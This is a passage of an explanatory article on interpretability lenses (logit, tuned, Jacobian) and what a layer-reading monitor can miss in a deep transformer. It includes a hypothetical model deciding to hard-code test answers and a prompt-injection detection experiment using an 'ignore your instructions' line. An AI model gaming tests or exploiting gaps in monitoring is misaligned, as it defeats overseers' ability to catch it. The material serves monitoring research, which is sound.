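# How deeper networks distribute late-stage computation and what it means for monitoring

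## Layers, the residual stream and what a monitor reads

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a design but differ in their learned weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two open models, the larger of which has 61 layers. Text enters at the bottom of the stack, each layer processes what the layers below have produced, and a prediction for the next token comes out at the top. This process is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again.

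An overseer who wants to catch a model deceiving someone or trying to cheat on a test can read the text it writes. The overseer can also read the numbers that pass from layer to layer, which may hold conclusions that never reach the text. At layer 30 of a 60-layer model, these numbers reflect only what the first 30 layers have computed, so the overseer may miss conclusions that form in later layers.

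How much an overseer loses by stopping early depends on late-stage computation, meaning whatever roughly the second half of the layers does on the way to the output. If those layers only refine a conclusion already present at layer 30, the overseer loses little. If they combine earlier results into something new, the overseer may have stopped just before the computation it needed to catch. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ask a closely related question, whether models with more layers build computations that a shallow model could not manage or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, helps in comparing models of different depths. For example, layer 30 of 60 is at 50%, and layer 20 of 32 is at 62.5%.

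### Inside a layer

A forward pass begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. The model keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is the residual stream. Its width is the same at every layer, but varies across models from hundreds of numbers in small ones to as many as tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It weighs the streams of the current token and the tokens before it, and adds a mixture to the current stream. The second sublayer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. In its classic form, it expands the vector to several times its width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attention mostly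 routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

Most current models rescale the input to each sublayer first, an arrangement known as pre-norm. With h for the stream as it enters a layer, the update is:

```
a = Attention(Norm(h))
m = MLP(Norm(h + a))
next h = h + a + m
```

The MLP receives h + a, so it can use what attention in the same layer has added. The normalization applies only to the copy that a sublayer takes as input, so the stream itself remains unscaled.

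After the last layer the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

```
logits = Norm(final h) × unembedding
probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j
```

Only the differences between logits affect the output probabilities. If one token's logit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, its odds relative to all the other tokens grow by a factor of about 2.7.

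A monitor has reason to read the residual stream rather than a model's other internal quantities because everything passes through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in a standard pre-norm transformer, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Information in the stream also moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that later layers can pass information back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model emits. For example, what layer 45 computes cannot reach layer 30, even on the next token, unless the model has output some of it as text in between.

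### The stream and one layer's output

Because each layer adds to the stream and does not replace it, the stream after layer 30 is a plain sum:

```
h after layer 30 = embedding + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₀ + m₃₀)
```

An overseer "at layer 30" could be reading either the layer's own output or the whole sum in the stream. The layer's output, a₃₀ + m₃₀, equals the stream just after the layer minus the stream just before it. The two are easy to confuse, which leads to bad inferences. A layer may add almost nothing while the stream carries a complete plan, and a large output from layer 30 may be a small change to a stream that has grown much larger.

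Reading the sum also has problems. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, note that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. An intermediate result can therefore appear at layer 12 and be gone by layer 30. The sum also doesn't show which layer added what. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes features from many layers back as still present but "no longer individually addressable".

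An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the layers below layer 25 of a 50-layer model therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. At layer 30 of a 60-layer model, the same count gives 120 times as many. Different pieces of information have to overlap in the same dimensions, so an overseer needs a tool to isolate any one of them.

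For a given text, the residual streams at layer 30, taken over every token position so far, fully determine what layers 31 to 60 will compute, given the model's weights. But a conclusion can follow from those vectors without being easy to read from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the danger in time to escape. On this account, later layers rearrange information about the input into a form that a simple classifier can use, without adding any.

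But the argument holds only if the overseer reads the vectors at every token position. An overseer who reads only the latest token's vector can miss information at an earlier token that attention will fetch at layer 35.

Some of the newest models change the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 widens it to four parallel copies. Each layer takes a learned blend of the four as its input and distributes its output among them, and another learned matrix mixes the copies between layers. In the larger model each copy has 7,168 numbers, so an overseer must either read all 28,672 per token or read only one of the blends. Kimi K3, which Kimi announced in July 2026, departs further from the plain sum by selectively retrieving representations from earlier depths. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains the general technique, in which the model learns weights over the earlier outputs so that a late layer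 can draw on one of them directly. Such a model may have no single vector at layer 30 through which all information from earlier layers must pass. The Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues studied have the ordinary stream, so the equations above hold for them as written.

### Three meanings of "spread out"

The claim that a deep network spreads its work over many layers can describe any of three arrangements, each with different consequences for monitoring a single layer.

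Gradual refinement means that many layers each make a small adjustment to the same prediction. The idea comes from image recognition, where Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a group of successive layers keeps improving its estimates of the same features and does not compute a fresh representation each time. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this a mathematical form. Write a layer's output as F and the network's prediction error, its loss, as L. To a first approximation,

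```
L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · (gradient of L at h)
```

so the loss falls when F points against the gradient. A refining layer then behaves like one small step of gradient descent, applied to the activations and not to the weights. The approximation is good only while F is small, which is also what "small adjustment" ought to mean. Under gradual refinement, an overseer at layer 30 finds a rough draft of the final answer, and moving up or down by a few layers changes little. The cases to worry about are the close ones, where the last few adjustments tip the balance.

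In serial composition, a later layer uses a result that an earlier layer computed. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes an idealised transformer as a short program without loops, in which each layer sets some variables and can look up all those set before. Suppose a model is writing code. Around layer 22 it computes that the automatic tests check only three inputs, and around layer 38 it combines this with the instruction to pass the tests and selects a plan to hard-code three answers. At layer 30 the overseer can find the fact about the tests, which is innocent by itself, but the decision to cheat does not exist yet. A detector might learn to predict the decision from that fact and the instruction, but it would then also go off whenever a model represented the same fact and wrote honest code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain of computation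 a system can do between points that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits that chain.

Layers are redundant when several do similar work, so that the others partly make up for the loss of one. Redundancy can be passive, as when two layers happen to add the same information. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes an active kind, in which a later layer increases its contribution after an earlier one is disabled. Redundancy mostly helps an overseer who reads the whole stream, since a signal with several sources is harder to miss. For an overseer who reads only layer 30's own output, a missing signal is weak evidence, because layer 27 or layer 33 may be producing it instead. Redundancy also means that a behaviour removed at one layer may survive elsewhere. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Finding one direction in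 the stream that turns refusals on and off does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

In Jastrzębski and colleagues' account, a single network can both build new representations and refine old ones, and different layers may do each to different degrees.

### A logit that rises by six

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a 60-layer model is about to produce a token that gives away a lie. At the start of the pass, the token's odds against all other tokens combined are 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. By the end, its logit has risen by 6, which multiplies the odds by about 403 and brings the probability to 80%. For simplicity, the example keeps the other logits fixed. It also keeps the factor in the final normalization at its end-of-pass value, as McGrath and colleagues do, so that the layers' direct contributions to a logit add up.

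The rise could come in twelve steps of 0.5, at layers 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 60. It could also come in one step. An overseer who converts the stream into a prediction early, roughly what the technique called the logit lens does, would get these readings:

| Stream read after | Twelve steps of 0.5 | One step of 6 at layer 20 | One step of 6 at layer 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
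| Layer 30 | 16.7% | 80.1% | 1.0% |
| Layer 50 | 59.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Layer 60 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

If the logit rises in a single step, a reading at the midpoint shows either the whole increase or none of it, depending on where the step falls. If it rises gradually, the reading shows half the increase in the logit, though much less than half the final probability. A monitor at layer 30 that fires at 50% therefore misses the gradual rise, while one that fires at 10% catches it. The lower threshold also causes false alarms, because some harmless tokens will reach 10% by the midpoint and then fade. No threshold lets a monitor at layer 30 catch the step at layer 45, because the logit has not yet risen.

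An overseer who reads only layer 30's own output does worse. In the gradual case, that output raises the logit by 0.5, which alone would raise the probability from its starting value of 1% to 1.6%. Layer 29's output shows nothing.

Removing one of the twelve steps, say the one at layer 5, could have three different effects. If the steps are independent adjustments, the logit rises by 5.5 instead of 6. If the layers are redundant, others make up part of the loss and the rise is between 5.5 and 6. If the remaining eleven steps all build on what layer 5 supplied, the whole rise may disappear. The overseer would get the same readings from the intact model in all three cases. To tell refinement, redundancy and composition apart, researchers have to interfere with the model, because watching a prediction grow from layer to layer is not enough.

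### Probes, monitors and their scores

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. For a yes-or-no question, the usual linear probe takes the dot product of the residual stream vector h and a learned vector w, then adds a constant b. The result is score = w · h + b, and a high score means yes. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear classifier probes as a general tool, compare them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they take readings without changing the model. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but it takes an intervention to establish that the model uses it.

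A monitor is any system that flags specified behaviour in a running model. A probe can be a monitor, and so can a second model that reads the first one's text. An edit, by contrast, changes the model's weights or activations to alter one fact, concept or behaviour.

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare an early prediction with the final one. It is the average, weighted by the final probabilities, of the logarithm of each token's final probability divided by its early probability. It is zero when the predictions are identical. In the example, the KL divergence between the final prediction and the reading at layer 30 is 0.97 in the gradual case and 3.2 when the single step comes at layer 45.

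The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day produces 10,000 false alarms in that time. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC covers every possible threshold, two monitors with the same AUROC can differ considerably at the low false-positive rates needed if people are to investigate the alarms.

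## Reading a prediction early with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens turns a residual stream from the middle of the stack into a prediction. It takes the vector that, say, layer 30 leaves behind, skips the 30 layers above it and goes straight to the model's last two operations:

```
logit lens at layer ℓ = Norm(h after layer ℓ) × unembedding
```

A researcher runs the model as usual and saves the stream at every layer and token position. Applying the formula and then the softmax to each saved vector gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The method needs no training, and one forward pass is enough to get readouts for every layer. The final stream is h after layer ℓ plus whatever the later layers add, so the readout at layer ℓ is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added zero.

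The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the earliest readouts were often nonsense or matched only the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's eventual top choice was usually among the leading candidates, and the later layers mostly reordered them. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call the sequence of readouts from first layer to last a prediction trajectory. GPT-2's trajectories weren't always smooth. When one text repeated a phrase about the word "plasma", that word became the top prediction only in the last few layers, although the model could have copied it from a few words back.

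Gradual refinement predicts a smooth trajectory, and Belrose and colleagues also tested the idea without a lens. In Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open research models, the output of each of the 32 layers pointed against the gradient of the loss at least 95% of the time, as Jastrzębski and colleagues' account requires. The cosine similarity between the output and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in size. This is far more than chance would give in so many dimensions, but most of each layer's output still pointed in directions with no immediate effect on the loss. Those directions could carry intermediate work that a readout of the next token would miss.

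### Bias and drift

The logit lens did not work well on other open models. On EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM, a multilingual model, and a small model from Meta's OPT family, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried keeping the last layer and skipping only the layers between it and the one being read, but this helped only partly.

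Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found that early-layer readouts also resemble the input in Mamba, a recurrent network with a residual stream. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a vector that has barely changed since the embedding decodes to the token it came from. Sharing the matrix can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 shares it too, but its early readouts rarely resemble the input.

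Belrose and colleagues identify two more general faults. One is bias. They averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages for the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so on average the final layer gives a typical token 16 to 32 times the probability the lens does. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, an observer can tell in advance which way the readout will move, so the trajectory can't be read as a belief that changes in response to evidence.

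The logit lens is biased because it assumes the later layers will add nothing. If they add roughly the same vector on every text, the network can come to rely on that vector as a constant, and the logit lens leaves it out.

The other fault is representational drift, in which a network stores the same information along different directions at different layers. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the stream's dimensions at each layer of Pythia 12B. Two dimensions with extreme values, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the covariance changed steadily with depth, so layers further apart were less alike. In several models it also changed sharply at the last layer. The unembedding fits the directions used at the final layer, so it can misread a vector that holds the right answer along other directions.

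### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both faults with a trained affine map, meaning a matrix A and a constant vector b, placed before the logit lens:

```
tuned lens at layer ℓ = Norm(A h + b) × unembedding      (separate A and b for each layer)
```

The vector b stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A turns the layer's directions into those the unembedding expects. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts A and b to minimize the average KL divergence between the final prediction and the lens's prediction:

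```
minimize, over many texts:  KL( final prediction ‖ tuned lens prediction )
```

The maps are trained to match the model's own output, including its mistakes, rather than the actual next word, because a lens trained on that word could learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned. Each map starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and could train a full set of maps in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

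### A stream with two dimensions

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens. If we ignore normalization, a token's logit is the dot product of the residual stream with that token's unembedding vector. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for Paris, (0, 1) for London and (−1, −1) for Rome.

At some middle layer the model has already computed its answer, but it stores the answer 90 degrees from the direction the unembedding reads. The remaining layers only rotate the residual stream 90 degrees clockwise, which takes (x, y) to (y, −x). If the answer is Paris, the middle stream is (0, 3), the later layers add (3, −3), and the final stream is (3, 0).

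The logit lens applied to (0, 3) gives logits of 0 for Paris, 3 for London and −3 for Rome, so it puts London at 95%. The final stream gives 3, 0 and −3, and the model predicts Paris at 95%. Two other texts go wrong in the same way:

| Model's answer | Middle stream | Logit lens at the middle | Final stream | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (0, 3) | London, 95.0% | (3, 0) | Paris, 95.0% |
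| London | (−3, 0) | Rome, 95.0% | (0, 3) | London, 95.0% |
| Rome | (2, −2) | Paris, 86.7% | (−2, −2) | Rome, 99.5% |

Training a tuned lens on these three texts recovers the rotation exactly:

```
A = |  0   1 |      b = ( 0, 0 )
    | −1   0 |
```

With this map, the lens matches the final prediction on all three texts, and the KL divergence on the Paris text falls from 2.7 to zero. The answer was already determined before the later layers, but an overseer with only the logit lens would have concluded that the model first predicted London and then changed to Paris.

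Drift in real models is less regular than a pure rotation, but it has a similar effect. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that decoding accuracy in the middle layers was 0.05 to 0.08 with the raw unembedding and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear map for each layer.

### How closely the tuned lens follows the model

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses by perplexity, which measures how badly a set of predictions fits the actual text. A perplexity of 20 is what a uniform guess among 20 tokens would score. Across the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer they tested, and its curves varied less from one model to another. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives layer-by-layer figures for a 12-layer model, in the form of how often the lens's top token was the true next token:

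| Stream read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The gap between the two lenses is widest around the middle layers and closes at the final layer, where no translation is needed. With the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first in at least one layer for 47% of positions. It ranked first at the final layer for 39%, so for about 8% of positions it ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the end.

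A lens trained on one layer or model can work on others. In Pythia 12B, a map trained at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with a modest loss, which grew as the layers' patterns of variation diverged. Belrose and colleagues also applied maps trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of chat conversations, these maps did about as well as maps trained on Vicuna itself. An overseer may therefore not need to train a new lens for a fine-tuned model.

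Later work found that the tuned lens extends to recurrent networks but does much worse on images. Paulo and colleagues found that it beat the logit lens at every layer of the Mamba and RWKV models they tried. *LatentLens* (2026) tested four language models paired with image encoders, looking at the positions where the model receives image data in place of words. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts from 7.1% to 8.9% in one pairing and lowered it in the other three. In one of those three, it helped at early layers but cut the share by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31. Next-token prediction may be a poor target at positions where the model isn't about to write a word.

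The tuned lens could closely match the model's output by using features that don't affect that output, so Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test. They searched the stream for the direction whose removal most changes the tuned lens's prediction, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the stream's component along it with its average over the data. They then removed each direction from the model's own stream at the same layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final prediction changed.

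At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, ranking directions by their influence on the tuned lens's prediction gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their influence on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens's prediction but little on the model's. A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from other texts. The two predictions tended to shift the same way, more so at later layers. These results are good evidence that the tuned lens reads features the model goes on to use, but they don't establish that the model has already used them by the layer being read.

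### Trajectories of unusual inputs

An overseer who reads a model's predictions at intermediate layers can see more accurate answers than the model finally gives. Belrose and colleagues gave models worked examples with wrong answers and then a question of the same kind. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one.

They then tried to detect prompt injection, in which hidden text in the input overrides the user's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine standard datasets, with and without an added line telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each question they recorded the log-probability of every option at every layer, and fitted two standard outlier detectors to the trajectories of normal prompts only. As a baseline they took the stream at one middle layer and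 measured its distance from the normal cases. The table gives AUROC on four of the datasets, using the better of the two detectors for each lens:

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after attack | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
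| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was perfect or nearly so on five of the nine datasets. But the single middle layer did as well on those five, and on a sixth, MC TACO, it scored 1.00 to the tuned lens's 0.74. ARC-Challenge was the only dataset where reading the whole trajectory clearly beat reading one layer. The trajectory reduces each layer to a few answer probabilities, while the single-layer baseline keeps the whole vector, which probably explains much of the baseline's success. All the attacks used the same wording, so near-perfect scores are weak evidence that either method would detect an attacker who varies it.

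### Guess-then-refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to quantify nostalgebraist's informal description. They ran GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on passages of English Wikipedia cut off at random points, and recorded the top token at each layer.

Very common tokens dominated the early readouts. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of these early predictions. When the first layer's top token was outside the thousand most frequent, the replacement rate was close to 100%. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern guess-then-refine, in which early layers produce statistical guesses and later layers revise them as they gather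 context.

Their fact-recall experiment measured the layer at which the right token first ranked first, for answers of one, two or three tokens. For one-token answers, this was around layer 15 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both models, but the later tokens took far fewer layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the averages were around layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third, or relative depths of 84%, 63% and 38%.

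By the third token, the model already has the first two in its context, and "City" is easy to predict after "New York". For an overseer, the readable conclusion appears deepest in the network just before an answer begins. These figures cover only questions the model got right. When it was wrong, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers, though the second token of a two-token answer still appeared in an earlier layer than the first.

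Grammatical words showed an even larger difference. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top at around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs at around layer 20. Part of this difference may be an artifact. If "the" tops the early readouts by default, it will seem to arrive early whenever it happens to be right. Gupta and colleagues got a similar ordering when they counted the last time a token entered the top ranks, but a default token that enters early and stays there would also produce that result.

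One experiment didn't depend on a lens. It took the residual stream from a model judging whether a film review was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. After insertion at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. So the model settles which kind of answer to give at one stage and chooses among the options later, which looks more like serial composition than gradual refinement. The tuned lens located this switch well in three of the models but failed in Llama 3 8B, where the readouts at the middle layers included "neutral", which was not one of the options.

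### The model's guesses or the lens's

With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern: rare tokens dominated the early layers. They put this down to the logit lens's failure at that depth, which is plausible. But it also means that the frequent guesses appear only after training a map, and the training objective alone could produce them. Take all the texts that leave the same vector in the stream at some layer. The lens has to give them all the same prediction q, while the model's final predictions p may differ. The best q is the average:

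```
average of KL(p ‖ q) is smallest when q = average of p
```

Training pushes the tuned lens's affine map towards the best readout of the model's final prediction, though the map can only approximate it. If an early layer holds no useful information, the best readout is the model's average prediction over all text, with the most common tokens on top. The lens would then show "the" at layer 1 even if nothing in the residual stream favoured it.

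Gupta and colleagues tested for such an artifact in two ways. First, they showed that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer. That rules out an inflated bias, but a lens with no information would also pass this test. Second, they trained a lens in which the token "the" counted a thousandth as much as usual, and "the" still came first in a very large share of early readouts.

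The second test is stronger but may not settle the matter. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that a single direction in the unembedding space of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models encodes how common every token is. A constant shift along that direction, learned from the other frequent tokens, would also raise the logit for "the".

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the vector b, the tuned lens's readouts became nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage at those depths therefore came from b, which is the same for every input.

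Models do fall back on token frequency by themselves, at least at the top of the stack. Liu and colleagues split the final stream, after normalization, into a part along the frequency direction and a remainder. The prediction then takes this form:

```
probability of a token ∝ (its frequency in the corpus)^λ × (support from the context)
```

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. On Wikipedia articles, λ started high and fell as the text went on. Splicing in a second article halfway made λ jump and then decline again. On shuffled text, it stayed high. These measurements use no lens and concern the final prediction, so they don't show whether the model relies on frequency at its first layer.

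Early layers probably hold a little information about the next token, and the trained lens fills in the rest from averages. A lens with no information about the input would give the same top token every time, and "the" makes up 4% to 5% of the corpus by Gupta and colleagues' count. In the *Darkness Visible* figures, the tuned lens scores 3.5% at the embedding, about what such a fixed guess would score, but 9.0% after one layer. If so, the 60% to 80% replacement rate shows how often the early information was insufficient, and it is weak evidence that the model formed a prediction and then discarded it.

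### Why an early readout does not date a computation

The same averaging can also mislead at later layers, where the stream holds real information. In the model with three cities, suppose that the stream at layer 10 holds only the fact that a text is about France. The model's final prediction is Paris for 90 of 100 such texts and London for the other 10, which are about the location of de Gaulle's wartime headquarters. A tuned lens at layer 10 will learn to give Paris about 90% on all 100 texts, although no layer has yet looked up a city. On the 10 exceptions, later readouts will change to London, and the model will seem to have revised its answer.

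Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one question, the model had to identify Mars, without naming it, to answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from a relative depth of 38% onward. The logit lens gave only fragments below 58%, then showed both "Mars" and "red" in the layers above. The Jacobian lens, a readout built from a layer's average effect on the output, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Unspoken steps like "Mars" sometimes appeared in the tuned lens's ranking, but below predictions of the output. When the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of these steps.

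The causal test described earlier does not solve this problem. In the French example, erasing "France" from the stream would change both the lens's prediction and the model's, since the model needs that fact to find the city. The lens and the model would agree on which feature matters, but the lens would still predict the city before the model had found it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, similarly explains that a lens fitted by regression gives the best guess at what the final layer will contain, so it picks up related concepts that later layers have yet to compute. Barez and colleagues also warn that the learned maps may obscure intermediate steps.

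The layer at which a prediction first appears depends partly on the choice of lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, one completion became visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens in the same model. The logit lens may have missed an answer that was already there, or the tuned lens may have predicted one that was not there yet, and the readouts alone aren't enough to tell which.

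An overseer can use a forecast as an alarm. If most inputs of a certain kind end in cheating, a warning at layer 20 helps even when the model settles on cheating only at layer 38. The forecast is a poor guide to where to intervene, though, because an edit at layer 20 would target a decision the model has not yet made.

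## The Jacobian lens and the layers that hold unspoken concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues measure how a model's output responds to small changes in the residual stream, and use the average response to translate the middle layers. This method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't require training a lens to predict the output. It often shows concepts that a model is using but doesn't write, such as "Mars" in the question whose answer was "red".

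### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we change one number in the residual stream after layer 30 by a tiny amount and let the remaining layers run. The numbers in the final stream all shift a little, at the current token and at any later tokens that attend to it. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of an intermediate number and a final number. It varies from text to text, because what the later layers do with a vector depends on the context. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it:

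```
J at layer ℓ = average of  ∂(final h at position t′) / ∂(h after layer ℓ at position t)
               over texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

Jacobian lens at layer ℓ = Norm(J h) × unembedding
```

The Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens if J were the identity matrix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, J was averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. It was computed only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. With ten texts, the Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses at finding known intermediate concepts.

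Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, thinks most of the Jacobian lens's gain over the logit lens comes from including later tokens. For example, a model retrieves "basketball" immediately after reading "Michael Jordan", but "basketball" is an unlikely next word, so a lens that considers only the next token can easily miss it.

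A small example shows how the method differs from the tuned lens. Suppose a middle layer holds a single number m, which is 1 if the text is about Mars and 0 if not, and the vocabulary is just "Mars" and "red". The later layers set the "Mars" logit to m. They set the "red" logit to 4 if m is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, which stands in for looking up the planet's colour. For a text about Mars, ignoring normalization, the readouts are:

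| | "Mars" logit | "red" logit | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 1 | 4 | red, 95.3% |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 4 | red, 95.3% |
| Jacobian lens | 1 | 0 | Mars, 73.1% |

As with the French capital, the tuned lens gives the answer too early. The Jacobian lens doesn't, because changing m from 1 to 1.001 doesn't cross the threshold, so the Jacobian for "red" is zero. Nanda makes the same point about real models, where a tiny change is too small to trigger the further processing that a concept normally would. Real networks have smoother steps than this one, so the Jacobian lens can still pick up some of the answer early. Averaging over many texts weakens this effect, since few of them ask for a planet's colour.

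### Which directions survive the averaging

An average of matrices need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show this for the Jacobians of four open models, and work out which directions the average favours. For a direction v of length 1,

```
length of J v = a(v) × ρτ(v) × ρc(v)
```

Here a(v) is how much a small change along v affects the final stream, on average. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence ρτ is high if the effect stays the same from one token to the next, as it might for the topic of a document. The context coherence ρc is high if the effect is the same in different texts.

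A direction that moves the final stream by 10 units in every text, but the opposite way in half of them, has a context coherence of zero and vanishes from the lens. A direction that moves the stream by only 2 units, always the same way, keeps its full 2. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed these effects in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. If they hold in large models, a concept that a model uses rarely, or differently in each situation, could strongly affect the model's behaviour and still be faint in the lens.

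The formula also doesn't depend on how much of the stream's variance a direction explains. That fits what Gurnee and colleagues measured in Sonnet 4.5, where about 25 lens vectors were typically active at once and together explained less than 10% of the variance. This small share has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part built from lens vectors, which held 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

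### Three bands of depth

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "fruit", "thinking" and "orange" in the middle layers. In the last few layers, it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

Gurnee and colleagues divide the stack into three bands: an early one with unreadable output, a middle one they call the workspace, and a final one that prepares the next token. The name "workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience about information that many parts of the brain can use at once. The three lenses behave differently across these bands:

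| Relative depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 38% | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | Mostly its constant b |
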